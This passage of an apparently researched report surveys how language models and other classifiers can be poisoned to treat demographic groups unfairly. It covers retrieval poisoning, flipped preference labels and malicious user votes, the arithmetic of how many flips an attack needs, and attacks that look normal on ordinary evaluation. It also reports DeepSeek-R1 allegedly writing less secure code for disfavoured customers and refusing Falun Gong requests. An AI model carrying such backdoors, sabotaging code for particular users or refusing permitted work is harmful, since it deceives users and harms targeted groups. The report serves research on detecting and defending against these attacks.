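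An adversary can also attack through the documents alone. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, describes a method called BRRA that needs little or no inside knowledge. The attacker adds plausible but biased documents to the collection, then turns the system's biased answers into new documents and adds those too, so each round gives the system more biased material to retrieve. Something similar could happen by accident if a system collected its own published answers.

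Bias in such a system doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval can make a model less fair even when the documents are clean, and that removing only some of the unfair documents still left it less fair. A company that saw its chatbot become more biased after adding a search system could reasonably blame the search system itself and overlook an attack.

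### Comparing the attacks

The effects in this table are measured on different scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The stereotype figures are again the highest readings during training.

| Attack | Access needed | Share of data | Size of effect | What ordinary evaluation shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a medical chatbot (Al Mamun and colleagues) | Upload an adapter that a developer uses | 1% | Refusal gap of 23 points | Few refusals for other patients; a comparison by the right ethnic group reveals the gap |
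| Refusal in CV screening (Al Mamun and colleagues) | Supply the adapter or part of its training data | 1% | 27% rejected, against 2% | Normal results for other universities |
| Refusal in federated learning (Al Mamun and colleagues) | Control one participant in ten | All of that participant's data | Refusal gap of 49 to 60 points | Helpfulness and safety scores close to normal |
| Stereotypes through stories (Cho and colleagues) | Supply synthetic data, preferably from the student's model family | 100% of fine-tuning data | Average rise of 16 to 25 points on BBQ | Content filters miss the stereotype; BBQ reveals it; general abilities probably fall |
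| Stereotypes through code (Cho and colleagues) | As for stories | 100% of fine-tuning data | Average rise of 2.5 to 16 points on BBQ | Content filters find almost nothing; BBQ reveals the larger effects |
| Negative slant with a topic trigger and GPT-4 examples (Das and colleagues) | Supply or control training data | 5% | Negativity rises from 0.13 to 0.25–0.53 | MMLU score unchanged |
| Negative slant with fixed words (Das and colleagues) | Control training and get the words into questions | 5% to 100% | Average negativity rises from 0.13 to 0.17–0.22 | MMLU score usually within 5 points of normal |
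| Biased retrieval (Bagwe and colleagues) | Publish an encoder and get documents into the collection | A small number of documents | High success rates reported | Designed to look normal without the trigger |

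## Can manipulated feedback teach a model to be unfair?

Manipulated feedback can probably teach a model to be unfair, but few experiments have tested this directly. Researchers have used it to switch off models' safety training and to make models promote brands and spread false news, which shows that it can steer a model's behavior more generally. Only two of the studies in this section involved a slant against a demographic group. One taught a model to write hostile remarks about refugees, and the other amplified claims that one gender is superior. Neither tested whether the model then gave members of the targeted group worse help.

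### How choices between answers become behaviour

Someone who poisons fine-tuning examples can supply the exact answers that the model should learn. A rater usually sees two answers that the model wrote and can only say which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers usually train it on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

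Two answers with the same score should each win half the time. If answer A scores 2.2 points more than answer B, A should win 90% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The reward model then takes the raters' place. In reinforcement learning, the language model answers many prompts, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far, the program usually maximises

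average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

where β sets the strength of the restraint.

A simpler method is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The developer can then show the user the highest-scoring answer or fine-tune the model on it. This can quickly amplify a rare behaviour. If a model gives a slanted answer 2% of the time, a batch of 32 answers has a 48% chance of containing at least one. If the reward model gives slanted answers higher scores, the developer will end up using one whenever the batch contains it.

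### How many choices an adversary must flip

Suppose raters compare a fair and an unfair answer to each prompt about a target group, and honest raters prefer the fair one 90% of the time. If an adversary flips a share f of these comparisons, the reward model learns from the following figures:

share preferring the fair answer = 0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f

reward difference = ln(share preferring the fair answer ÷ share preferring the unfair answer)

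| Comparisons flipped | Fair answer preferred | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.3 |

If an adversary flips 50% of the comparisons about the target group, the reward model scores fair and unfair answers equally, and at 60% it scores the unfair answers higher. If prompts about that group are 2% of the data, flipping 60% of their comparisons changes only 1.2% of the total.

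This assumes that the reward model can distinguish these prompts from the rest. If it couldn't, it would learn a single preference for everyone, and the flips would only lower the reward difference from 2.2 to 2.1. The distinction is easiest to learn when the prompts name the group, as with group-specific backdoors.

Even a small negative reward difference can have a large effect. In theory, fully optimising the reinforcement learning formula multiplies the odds of a fair answer by e^(reward difference ÷ β). If β is 0.1, a model that originally gave fair and unfair answers equally often would end up giving fair ones only 4% of the time, but a model that was originally fair 99% of the time would still be fair about 80% of the time. Feedback therefore works best on behaviour that the model already shows quite often.

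The usual check on a reward model is how often it agrees with honest raters on new comparisons. In this example, agreement would fall from 90% to 88.4%, which the owner could easily overlook. On just the prompts about the target group, it would fall from 90% to 10%.

The adversary's main difficulty is reaching enough of the comparisons about the target group. A dishonest rater who does 1.2% of the work, assigned at random, sees only 1.2% of those comparisons. To flip 60% of them, the rater must be able to choose which prompts to judge. Someone who can add comparisons but not alter existing ones must add more than 80 for every 100 honest comparisons about the group.

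### The first experiments with reward models

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious rater who both writes prompts and judges the answers. The rater puts a secret word in harmful prompts and always prefers the more harmful answer. This is meant to let the word disable the model's safety training later, not to turn the model against a particular group.

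Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, was enough to corrupt the reward models. When the trigger was present, they scored the safer answer higher in about 44% of test pairs, down from 75%. Their accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

Corrupting the language model itself required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, which Rando and Tramèr think may be impractical. The attacker doesn't directly control the scores at that stage, because the reward model assigns them. Poisoning 3% was enough when the attack covered a single harmful topic, so a narrow target may again require less poisoned data.

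In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack closer to planted unfairness. It used no trigger and aimed to make a model mention one of six targets, including refugees, Pfizer and Coca-Cola, in a positive or negative tone. The attacker could add whole comparisons, with slanted answers written by another language model, and could also poison the fine-tuning data. Poisoned comparisons made up 1% of a dataset from Reddit and 4.6% of a smaller one from Anthropic.

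The table shows how often the model's answers mentioned refugees in the intended tone after fine-tuning and after each round of best-of-N training.

| Dataset | Intended tone | After fine-tuning | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Negative | 3.0% | 9.7% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Anthropic | Negative | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Reddit | Positive | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
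| Anthropic | Positive | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |

The negative attack worked to some extent on the Reddit data and failed on the Anthropic data, where the fine-tuned model rarely produced a hostile answer for the reward model to pick. The reward model's preference was also weaker there. It chose the hostile answer over the original good one 73% of the time, compared with 88% for the Reddit data. Even the 1.9% is uncertain, because the program that classified tone was correct for only 80% of the answers that Baumgärtner and colleagues checked from the negative attacks on that dataset.

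The slant also spread from refugees to migrants. When the researchers replaced "refugees" with "migrants" in the hostile answers, the poisoned reward model trained on the Reddit data still preferred those answers 86% of the time. An unpoisoned reward model preferred negative answers 67% of the time, averaged over all six targets. On ordinary comparisons, the poisoned model was as accurate as an unpoisoned one.

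A user would probably have noticed this attack, because the remarks appeared in answers to unrelated questions. In one poisoned training example, the answer to a question about becoming a pastry chef added that bakeries shouldn't hire refugees. An adversary who wanted to stay hidden would have to limit the hostility to questions where it seemed relevant. Baumgärtner and colleagues left that for later work.

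### Training without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices themselves. It minimises

−log [1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(c − d))]

where c is the logarithm of how many times likelier the chosen answer has become since training began, and d is the same figure for the rejected answer. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with βc and βd in place of the two scores. The arithmetic of flipped choices is therefore the same, but there is no separate reward model to inspect.

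In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to test 22 models. In one test, they poisoned 3% of the comparisons to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a trigger was present. The rise in answers mentioning immigration ranged from 0.07 to 82 percentage points across the models. Immigration is a topic rather than a group of people, and the test counted all mentions, hostile or not.

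Larger models were not reliably safer. Across the four targets, the average rise was 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 points in one with 14 billion weights, but in the Yi-1.5 family the largest model was the most resistant. In another test, a version of DPO designed to handle random labelling mistakes gave little protection, probably because random mistakes partly cancel out while an adversary's flips all push the same way.

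Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and its effect, and warn that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model dramatically. Their formulas predict the size of the change poorly. For one model, the formula predicts that at a 3% poisoning rate about 6% of answers would mention Tesla, but in the main experiment mentions rose by 65 points.

A model can learn a preference without fully acting on it. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured negative remarks about AI. The models learned to rate answers with such remarks as more likely, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote.

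Two other recent papers study how few flips an attacker needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how to reduce the number of flips in a poisoned dataset while still producing the same reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for the smallest set of flips that brings a model trained with DPO within a chosen distance of the one the attacker wants.

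The attacker can plan this because, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), each flip changes that comparison's pull on the weights by a fixed amount, which the attacker can calculate before training. This is exactly true only if c − d is a linear function of the weights. In a full language model it isn't, so the calculation would be an approximation.

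*SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons installed a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, and flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. Both figures are far below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for reinforcement learning, but the attacks had different aims. These theories and experiments concern steering in general, and none targeted a demographic group.

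### Votes from ordinary users

Internet users turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive in 2016 by talking to it. Chatbot users can also often give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some developers train on those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could use such votes to change a model for everybody.

Because the attacker can't write the model's answers, they write a prompt that makes it choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then vote for the false one whenever it appears. The prompting step also works on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43% of the time, but the training experiments used much weaker models with 7 billion weights.

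In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 votes were malicious. The developer trained the model with KTO, which learns from votes on single responses instead of comparisons between two. Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% to 65%, depending on the attacker's prompt, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

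Answers to open-ended questions were harder to influence. The false claim about the animal did not appear in the model's answers at this amount of poison, and in a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, planted content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of solutions with 200 malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing habit is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, a familiar stereotype might also be easier to strengthen, but they did not test one.

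The attack was much weaker with DPO, although Hillel and colleagues call its effects comparable to those under KTO. The multiple-choice figure was 11%, compared with 51% under KTO, and the false claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

They also found that the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. An attack using a false financial headline still succeeded 73% of the time when 10,000 ordinary votes outnumbered the malicious ones by 100 to 1. Before the attack, the model had agreed with such headlines 34% of the time. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, because training twice on data that was 3% poisoned had less effect than training once on data that was 5% poisoned.

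The two results are compatible because repeating the same examples differs from adding new ones. Also, the ordinary votes in the headline test came from a general dataset, so few would have contradicted the attacker. In the worked example, too, honest comparisons reduce the harm only if they are about the target group. An adversary therefore needs fewer votes to slant answers about a small group that other users rarely mention.

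Users also vote on public leaderboards that rank models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how a manipulator could raise a model's rank by adding votes only in the language where the model does best. These votes affect how people compare models without changing how the models behave, and they don't target any group.

### When the slanted answers are better written

An adversary may not need dishonest raters. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that honest feedback can amplify a slant if the slanted answers are also the better ones. Raters record which answer is better but not why, so the reward model can learn to reward both the quality and the slant.

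To produce the slanted answers in this study, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on text from GPT-4.1-mini. They trained it to give either a good answer with the slant or a poor answer without it when a common phrase appeared in the prompt. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of human raters.

The main test used a harmless slant, a tendency to mention AI. In 41.2% of the comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%, so the result didn't depend on GPT-4.1's preferences. Both reinforcement learning and DPO raised the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%.

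Hahm and colleagues then trained models with nine other slants, including sexism (claims that one gender is superior). Best-of-N sampling amplified all nine. The sexism result is the study's only evidence about a demographic group, and it concerns what the model said, not how well it served men or women.

Best-of-N sampling did not amplify the slant when slanted and neutral answers were equally good, but when the slanted ones were even slightly better, their share rose from 11% to 33%. The researchers also mixed comparisons in which a slanted answer beat a neutral one into ordinary data. When these comparisons made up 5% of the data, they amplified the slant about as much as when they made up 41.2%, the share in the main test.

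Four independent reward models that did not favour the slant still amplified it, because they picked the better answers. Testing a reward model for prejudice would therefore not have revealed the problem. Several existing methods of making reward models more robust reduced the slant in reinforcement learning, but also removed much of the improvement in quality.

An adversary could exploit this by uploading a model trained to link quality with prejudice, so that its better answers are also more prejudiced. A developer's honest raters would then reinforce the prejudice by choosing the better answers. The developer would need to collect feedback on that model's own answers. When Hahm and colleagues used the slanted comparisons to train two ordinary models without the link, mentions of AI rose only from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

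It is an open question whether such a link arises naturally with a harmful prejudice, but reward models do learn to favor superficial features by accident. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of answers from a widely used training set and found that raters preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. Reward models trained on that set favored jargon far more than people did, and their rankings differed from people's on over half of the test pairs designed to differ in jargon.

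Some of these faults are hard to remove. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, in *One Bias After Another*. A simple correction reduced the models' biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but did not work well on flattery or on a preference for particular models' writing styles. The researchers suggest that such biases resist correction because they are mixed up with signs of quality, and expect fairness to be similarly difficult.

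## Does training a model to be fair protect it?

Fairness training gives little protection against an adversary who controls part of the training data, and it can make an attack easier. The usual method constrains the gap between groups, but it measures that gap on training data that the adversary has altered.

A fairness constraint also gives a small group's records more influence, so corrupting them has more effect. If 5% of the records come from the target group and the rest from the comparison group, changing one target-group record shifts that group's approval rate 19 times as much as changing one comparison-group record shifts the comparison group's rate.

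Suppose a lender has 10,000 past applications, 500 of them from the target group, and its model approves 60% of each group. An adversary replaces 100 random records with invented applications from excellent applicants, all marked as members of the target group. About 495 genuine target-group records remain, so the adversary now supplies 17% of that group's data. If the model approves all the invented applicants, the group's approval rate appears to rise to 67%.

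The training program now has to close a 7-point gap that seems to favour the target group. If it does so by turning down genuine applicants from that group, their approval rate falls by 8 points to 52%. The fairness constraint caused this drop, since the invented records all had sensible labels and might have done no harm in ordinary training.

### A limit that more data cannot remove

In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) asked what any training method could guarantee against such an adversary. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a method, given enough data, very probably finds a model close to the best one available.

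The analysis assumes a malicious adversary. Each training record has probability α of being randomly selected, and the adversary can replace the selected records with anything. The adversary knows the training method, the true population and all the honest records, and has unlimited computing power. The learner sees only the final dataset and must choose a model from a fixed set.

For demographic parity, they prove that some sets of candidates are unsafe whatever training method the developer uses. For any method, there is a population and an adversary for which, with a probability of at least one half, the chosen model is worse than the best candidate by at least these amounts:

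extra error = α ÷ (1 − α)

extra parity gap = α ÷ (2 × P₀ × (1 − P₀) × (1 − α))

When the smaller group's share of the population, P₀, is small, the extra gap is roughly half of α ÷ P₀, where α is the corruption rate. With 1% corruption and a group that makes up 5% of the population, the extra gap is 10.6 points, while the extra error is only 1 point. If the two groups were the same size, the extra gap would be 2 points. For the 5% group, the bound reaches 100 points at about 8.7% corruption.

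The proof uses two populations that need different models but look identical after the attack. For example, nearly all applicants could be either qualified members of the comparison group or unqualified members of the target group, and both candidate models classify them correctly. The few remaining applicants mention chess or rowing. One model accepts the chess players and rejects the rowers, and the other does the reverse. The table shows these remaining applicants' share of all records when α is 1%.

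| Applicants | Honest data, population 1 | Honest data, population 2 | Corrupted data, either population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, target group, qualified | 0.505% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Chess, comparison group, unqualified | 0 | 0.505% | 0.5% |
| Rowing, target group, qualified | 0 | 0.505% | 0.5% |
| Rowing, comparison group, unqualified | 0.505% | 0 | 0.5% |

The adversary adds just enough false records to make the last column the same for both populations. Any method will then choose the wrong model at least half the time in one of the two populations. More data only makes the estimates of the percentages in that column more precise, so the bound does not shrink.

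The wrong model rejects every qualified member of the target group, which raises the parity gap to 100 points. The gap is already 89 points under the right model, because only a tenth of the target group is qualified. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict a 10.6-point increase in an ordinary lending dataset. A set of candidate models is also trivially safe if one of them approves everybody, because a learner can always choose that useless but perfectly fair model.

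Another of their theorems is closer to planted unfairness. In some cases, the adversary can add a parity gap of α ÷ (2 × P₀), or 10 points in the same example, and still leave the model as accurate as the best candidate, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the gap.

Equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among qualified people, can be even more fragile. The gap that corruption adds depends on how many records come from qualified people in the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of the records and only a fifth of its members are qualified, corrupting 1% of the records can widen the gap by about 50 percentage points.

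Konstantinov and Lampert also describe training methods whose worst-case results match these limits up to a constant factor, but that constant matters in practice. Even with unlimited data, their guarantee for one of these methods rules out a completely unfair model only if α is less than about P₀ ÷ 21. For a 5% group, corruption would have to be below about 0.24%.

### Stricter constraints, larger gaps

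In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) attacked logistic regression models trained on COMPAS and UCI Adult. Their attacker knew the training data, the type of model and the fairness constraint. In the main COMPAS comparison, the attacker added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. The weaker attack added only real records with their true labels, and the stronger one could also flip labels. The table shows the equalised odds gap between racial groups on clean COMPAS test data, in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs.

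| Training data | No constraint | Gap limited to 10 points | Gap limited to 1 point | No gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| With randomly chosen records, labels flipped | 23 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| With real records chosen by the attacker | 26 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| With records chosen by the attacker, labels flipped where useful | 28 | 28 | 39 | 55 |

The constraints worked well on clean data and against random mistakes, so they are still useful against accidental misalignment. But they failed against a deliberate attack, and the strictest constraint led to the largest gap.

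The most effective attack placed most of its poisoned records in the smallest subgroup, people in the smaller racial group who had its rarer label. This subgroup had only about 150 clean training records, and the attacker had about 210 poisoned ones to place. Models trained without a fairness constraint misclassified nearly all the poisoned records, so they were barely affected. Models trained with one had to fit some of the poisoned records to make the groups' error rates match on the training data.

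But the comparison with unconstrained models is uneven. Chang and colleagues designed their attacks to reduce accuracy, and the extra unfairness was a side effect. Their attack on the unconstrained models ignored fairness, so the figures of 26 and 28 don't show what an attacker seeking unfairness could have achieved. The experiment also kept only easy COMPAS cases as clean data and left the hard ones for the attacker to use, as Van and colleagues later did.

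The size of the effect is also uncertain. Van and colleagues tested another attack that chose real records with true labels, and the gap in models trained to allow no gap rose from 9.5 to 15.6 points, far less than the rise from 7 to 53.

In the models trained with fairness constraints, accuracy fell more for the larger racial group, so the attack would suit a saboteur better than someone targeting a minority.

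Some developers want to help small groups but have no record of who belongs to them. They may use methods that give more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong or that form unusually small clusters. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that such methods also pick out poisoned images. Two of them picked out 98% to 100% of the poisoned images, compared with 93% to 97% of images from the smallest genuine group and at most 13% of those from the largest groups. In one case, the extra weight raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

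Defences that delete unusual examples have the reverse problem. They removed genuine minority examples along with the poison, which in one test cut accuracy for the worst-served group from 55% to 41%. Combining these defences with fair training did not solve the problem. A defence strict enough to stop the attack deleted too many minority examples, while a lenient one left some poison in the data, and fair training then gave that poison extra weight.

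### Randomised decisions save accuracy, not fairness

In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion by letting an ordinary model make some decisions at random. For each group, they choose the share of decisions to randomize and the probability that a randomized decision is an approval. A developer can then satisfy a fairness constraint by slightly adjusting a good model, whereas the learner in Konstantinov and Lampert's proof had to choose between two fixed models.

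How much this helps depends on the fairness requirement. The table shows how much an adversary can reduce overall accuracy in the worst case, ignoring constant factors.

| Requirement | Meaning | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | α |
| Calibration | In each group, 60% of people with a score of 60% are qualified, and so on | At most α |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among qualified people | √α |
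| Equalised odds | Equal true and false positive rates | A fixed amount, even if α is tiny |
| Predictive parity | Approved people equally likely to be qualified | A fixed amount, even if α is tiny |

Even without a fairness constraint, the best achievable loss is proportional to α. If α is 1%, √α is 10%, ten times as large.

Equal opportunity loses more accuracy because a high approval rate is easily distorted in ways that are hard to correct. Suppose a model approves 95% of the qualified people in a small group. A few false records can make that rate look like 100%. To lower it again, the learner would have to find those records among the genuine ones, so it may lose less accuracy by approving nearly everyone in the larger group as well.

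Predictive parity can fail completely when the small group's share of the data is about α. The adversary copies every record from that group and gives each copy the opposite label. No model can then do better than a coin flip for those people, and the constraint forces the model to do just as badly for everyone else.

Blum and colleagues assume unlimited data, at least one candidate model that is exactly fair on the true population, and a reasonable share of qualified people in each group. For calibration, they also assume the learner can redraw the score bands after the attack. Their method treats people differently by group, which might itself count as discrimination in hiring or lending.

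A more serious limitation is that they require the model to be fair only on the corrupted data. In the lending example, the developer could randomly reject 10% of the target-group applicants the model would otherwise approve. The group's approval rate in the corrupted data would fall from 67% to the required 60%, but the rate for its genuine applicants would fall from 60% to 54%. At most 0.3% of all decisions would change, so overall accuracy would hardly fall. By Blum and colleagues' bound, corrupting 1% of the data can distort the apparent approval rate of a group that makes up 5% of the data by up to 17 points, so a model that looks perfectly fair in training could have a true gap of up to that size.

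Stronger guarantees are possible if the adversary can do less. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) considers an adversary who can choose which records to alter but can change only the group recorded for each person. Its method has proven guarantees as long as the groups are not too small.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies adversaries who can change everything in a record, including one who chooses which records to corrupt. It proves that the best possible error requires improper learners, which can produce models outside the original set of candidates, such as Blum's randomised models. It also connects this theory to multiaccuracy, a fairness requirement that predictions be right on average for each of many groups. However, these results are about error and do not limit the gap that an adversary can create.

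### Comparing data from several sources

A developer who knows which source each record came from can escape the limit that applies to a single dataset. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved this for accuracy in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. If an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the records in one dataset, no amount of data lets a learner approach the lowest possible error. If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the sources, learning is still possible because the other sources remain intact and resemble each other.

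Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, extended the idea to demographic parity. Their method filters out suspicious sources before ordinary fairness training begins. It compares each pair of sources and adds up three differences:

- the largest difference in parity gap that any candidate model could show between them
- the largest difference in error that any candidate model could show between them
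- the difference in the protected group's share of the records

With five sources, the program lists each source's differences from all five, including zero for itself, and takes the third smallest. It keeps the three sources for which this number is lowest. An honest source resembles at least two other honest sources, so its third-smallest difference is small. Two corrupt sources may resemble each other, but each one's third-smallest difference still comes from a comparison with an honest source. A corrupt source can still get through if it closely resembles the honest ones on all three measures, but then it can do little harm to overall accuracy or to parity between the two groups.

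Iofinova and colleagues prove that this works against any adversary who controls fewer than half of the data sources, as long as the sources are similar and provide enough data. They also tested 11 scenarios, including Mehrabi's anchoring attack. The table shows the largest parity gap between men and women in any scenario, in percentage points.

| Data | Corrupt sources | Fairness training alone | With FLEA | Using only the honest sources |
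|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 2 of 5 | 22.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS | 2 of 5 | 21.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| German credit | 2 of 5 | 21.3 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| US census, one source per state | 20 of 51 | 26.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| US census, one source per state | 25 of 51 | 26.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

FLEA almost matched a learner that knew which sources were honest, except when nearly half the sources were corrupt. None of the attacks was designed to evade the filter, so the theorem is the only evidence that FLEA works against an adversary who knows about the filter.

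An honest majority is hard to ensure in practice. The sources have to be independent, because five hospitals that use the same labelling contractor may all be corrupt if the contractor is. An adversary who can easily register new sources could also create a majority. And the developer must keep the sources apart until after filtering, because the filter has nothing to compare in a web-scraped dataset that has already mixed thousands of contributors.

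The theorem applies only if honest sources also resemble each other, with distributions that differ from the true population by less than one eighteenth of the smaller group's share. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the difference must be less than 0.28%, which real hospitals or banks are unlikely to achieve. The experiments defined groups by gender, so they don't show how well the filter protects a very small group when sources differ.

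The guarantee covers only demographic parity between the chosen groups. If 1% of a source's records carry a trigger, they may change the source's overall error and parity gap too little for the filter to detect. Fairness constraints can also miss the trigger because they limit the same averages that an audit measures.

FLEA needs all the data in one place, which federated learning is meant to avoid. For federated learning, Trivedi and colleagues prove that their rule also limits the influence of a colluding minority. If the server also caps the size of each update, they prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the shared model, but not on how unfair the finished model can be. Both the rule and the proof assume honest reports.

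A developer who can't count on most data sources being honest can use trusted data instead. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes a method that makes no assumption about how many sources are corrupt but needs a reference dataset that is certain to be clean. Even a modest trusted sample is useful for testing the finished model. If approval rates are near 50%, a sample of about 3,600 cases, with about 180 (5%) from the group of concern, gives an 80% chance of detecting a parity gap of 10.6 percentage points.

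## Has this happened in deployed systems?

Nobody has yet confirmed a case of planted unfairness in an AI model that the public uses, although several incidents come close. A confirmed case would need evidence of three things:

- **Unequal treatment.** The system serves one group worse than a comparable group, or abuses it.
- **An internal cause.** The difference comes from the model's weights, its standing instructions or the software around it, and not from chance or from one user's request.
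- **Intent.** Someone meant to disadvantage that group. A deliberate change to the system isn't enough, because it can have effects that nobody wanted.

Intent is the hardest to establish. It usually takes an admission, internal documents, or code with only one plausible purpose.

### DeepSeek-R1 and customers Beijing dislikes

The best-known case concerns DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the US security company CrowdStrike, tested whether the model wrote less secure code for customers the Chinese Communist Party might object to.

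The researchers used 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which named a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then rated the security of the code.

CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It calls this an increase of almost 50%, but by these figures the increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. It also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

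In a follow-up, the researchers used a prompt about Uyghurs to request a complete web app. The model built a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the app had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had flaws too, but CrowdStrike describes them as much milder.

The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, it often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning trace, the text a model generates before it answers. The researchers ran the published weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model.

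### How strong is the evidence about insecure code?

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its most striking results, since the 27% figure is for one very specific customer. Selecting results this way is a serious problem when researchers test so many descriptions. Each description received 250 answers, so the figure for this customer (27.2%) represents 68 answers. If the researchers had tested only one description, a difference this large from the baseline would have had about a 3% chance of arising by luck. With 120 descriptions, luck alone should produce three or four such differences.

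This calculation treats the answers as independent, and a task-by-task comparison might give stronger evidence. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant, but it doesn't publish its test or most of the rates. Results pooled across versions would be more convincing. The number of versions is consistent with each place or group appearing in 12 of them, which would give 3,000 answers about Tibet instead of 250.

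The AI judge is another source of doubt. A person checked 85 of its ratings and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random errors can't explain the gap, because they tend to make a real gap look smaller. If the judge was wrong about 9% of both secure and vulnerable answers, the true gap would be 10 points instead of 8.2. But if the judge rated code for Tibetan customers more harshly, it could create a gap where none existed. The check could not rule out this bias because it covered fewer than one answer for each version of the prompt.

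CrowdStrike also sells protection against security threats, so it benefits from publicity about risky AI models. The finding may still be right, but this incentive makes independent replication more important.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz tried several methods with a colleague and found no noticeable effect. In the closest replication, they compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control on 20 tasks, running each task five times. They also tried simpler yes-or-no ratings and a public set of 282 coding prompts scored by software instead of an AI judge. In another test, the model solved programming problems normally for a fictional Falun Gong company and started refusing only when the prompt linked the company to a "terrorist group".

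These tests were too small to refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, they had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. An 80% chance would have required about 410 answers per condition. The teams also seem to have measured different things, since the replication rated about 85% of the model's code vulnerable even without a trigger. The researchers warn that their own approach may be at fault, and that CrowdStrike left out many details of how it ran its tests.

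Later tests found similar patterns in other Chinese models, but with different customers. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Among the other three Chinese models, two scores rose, by 5% and 20%, and one did not change. Claude's score fell by 18%.

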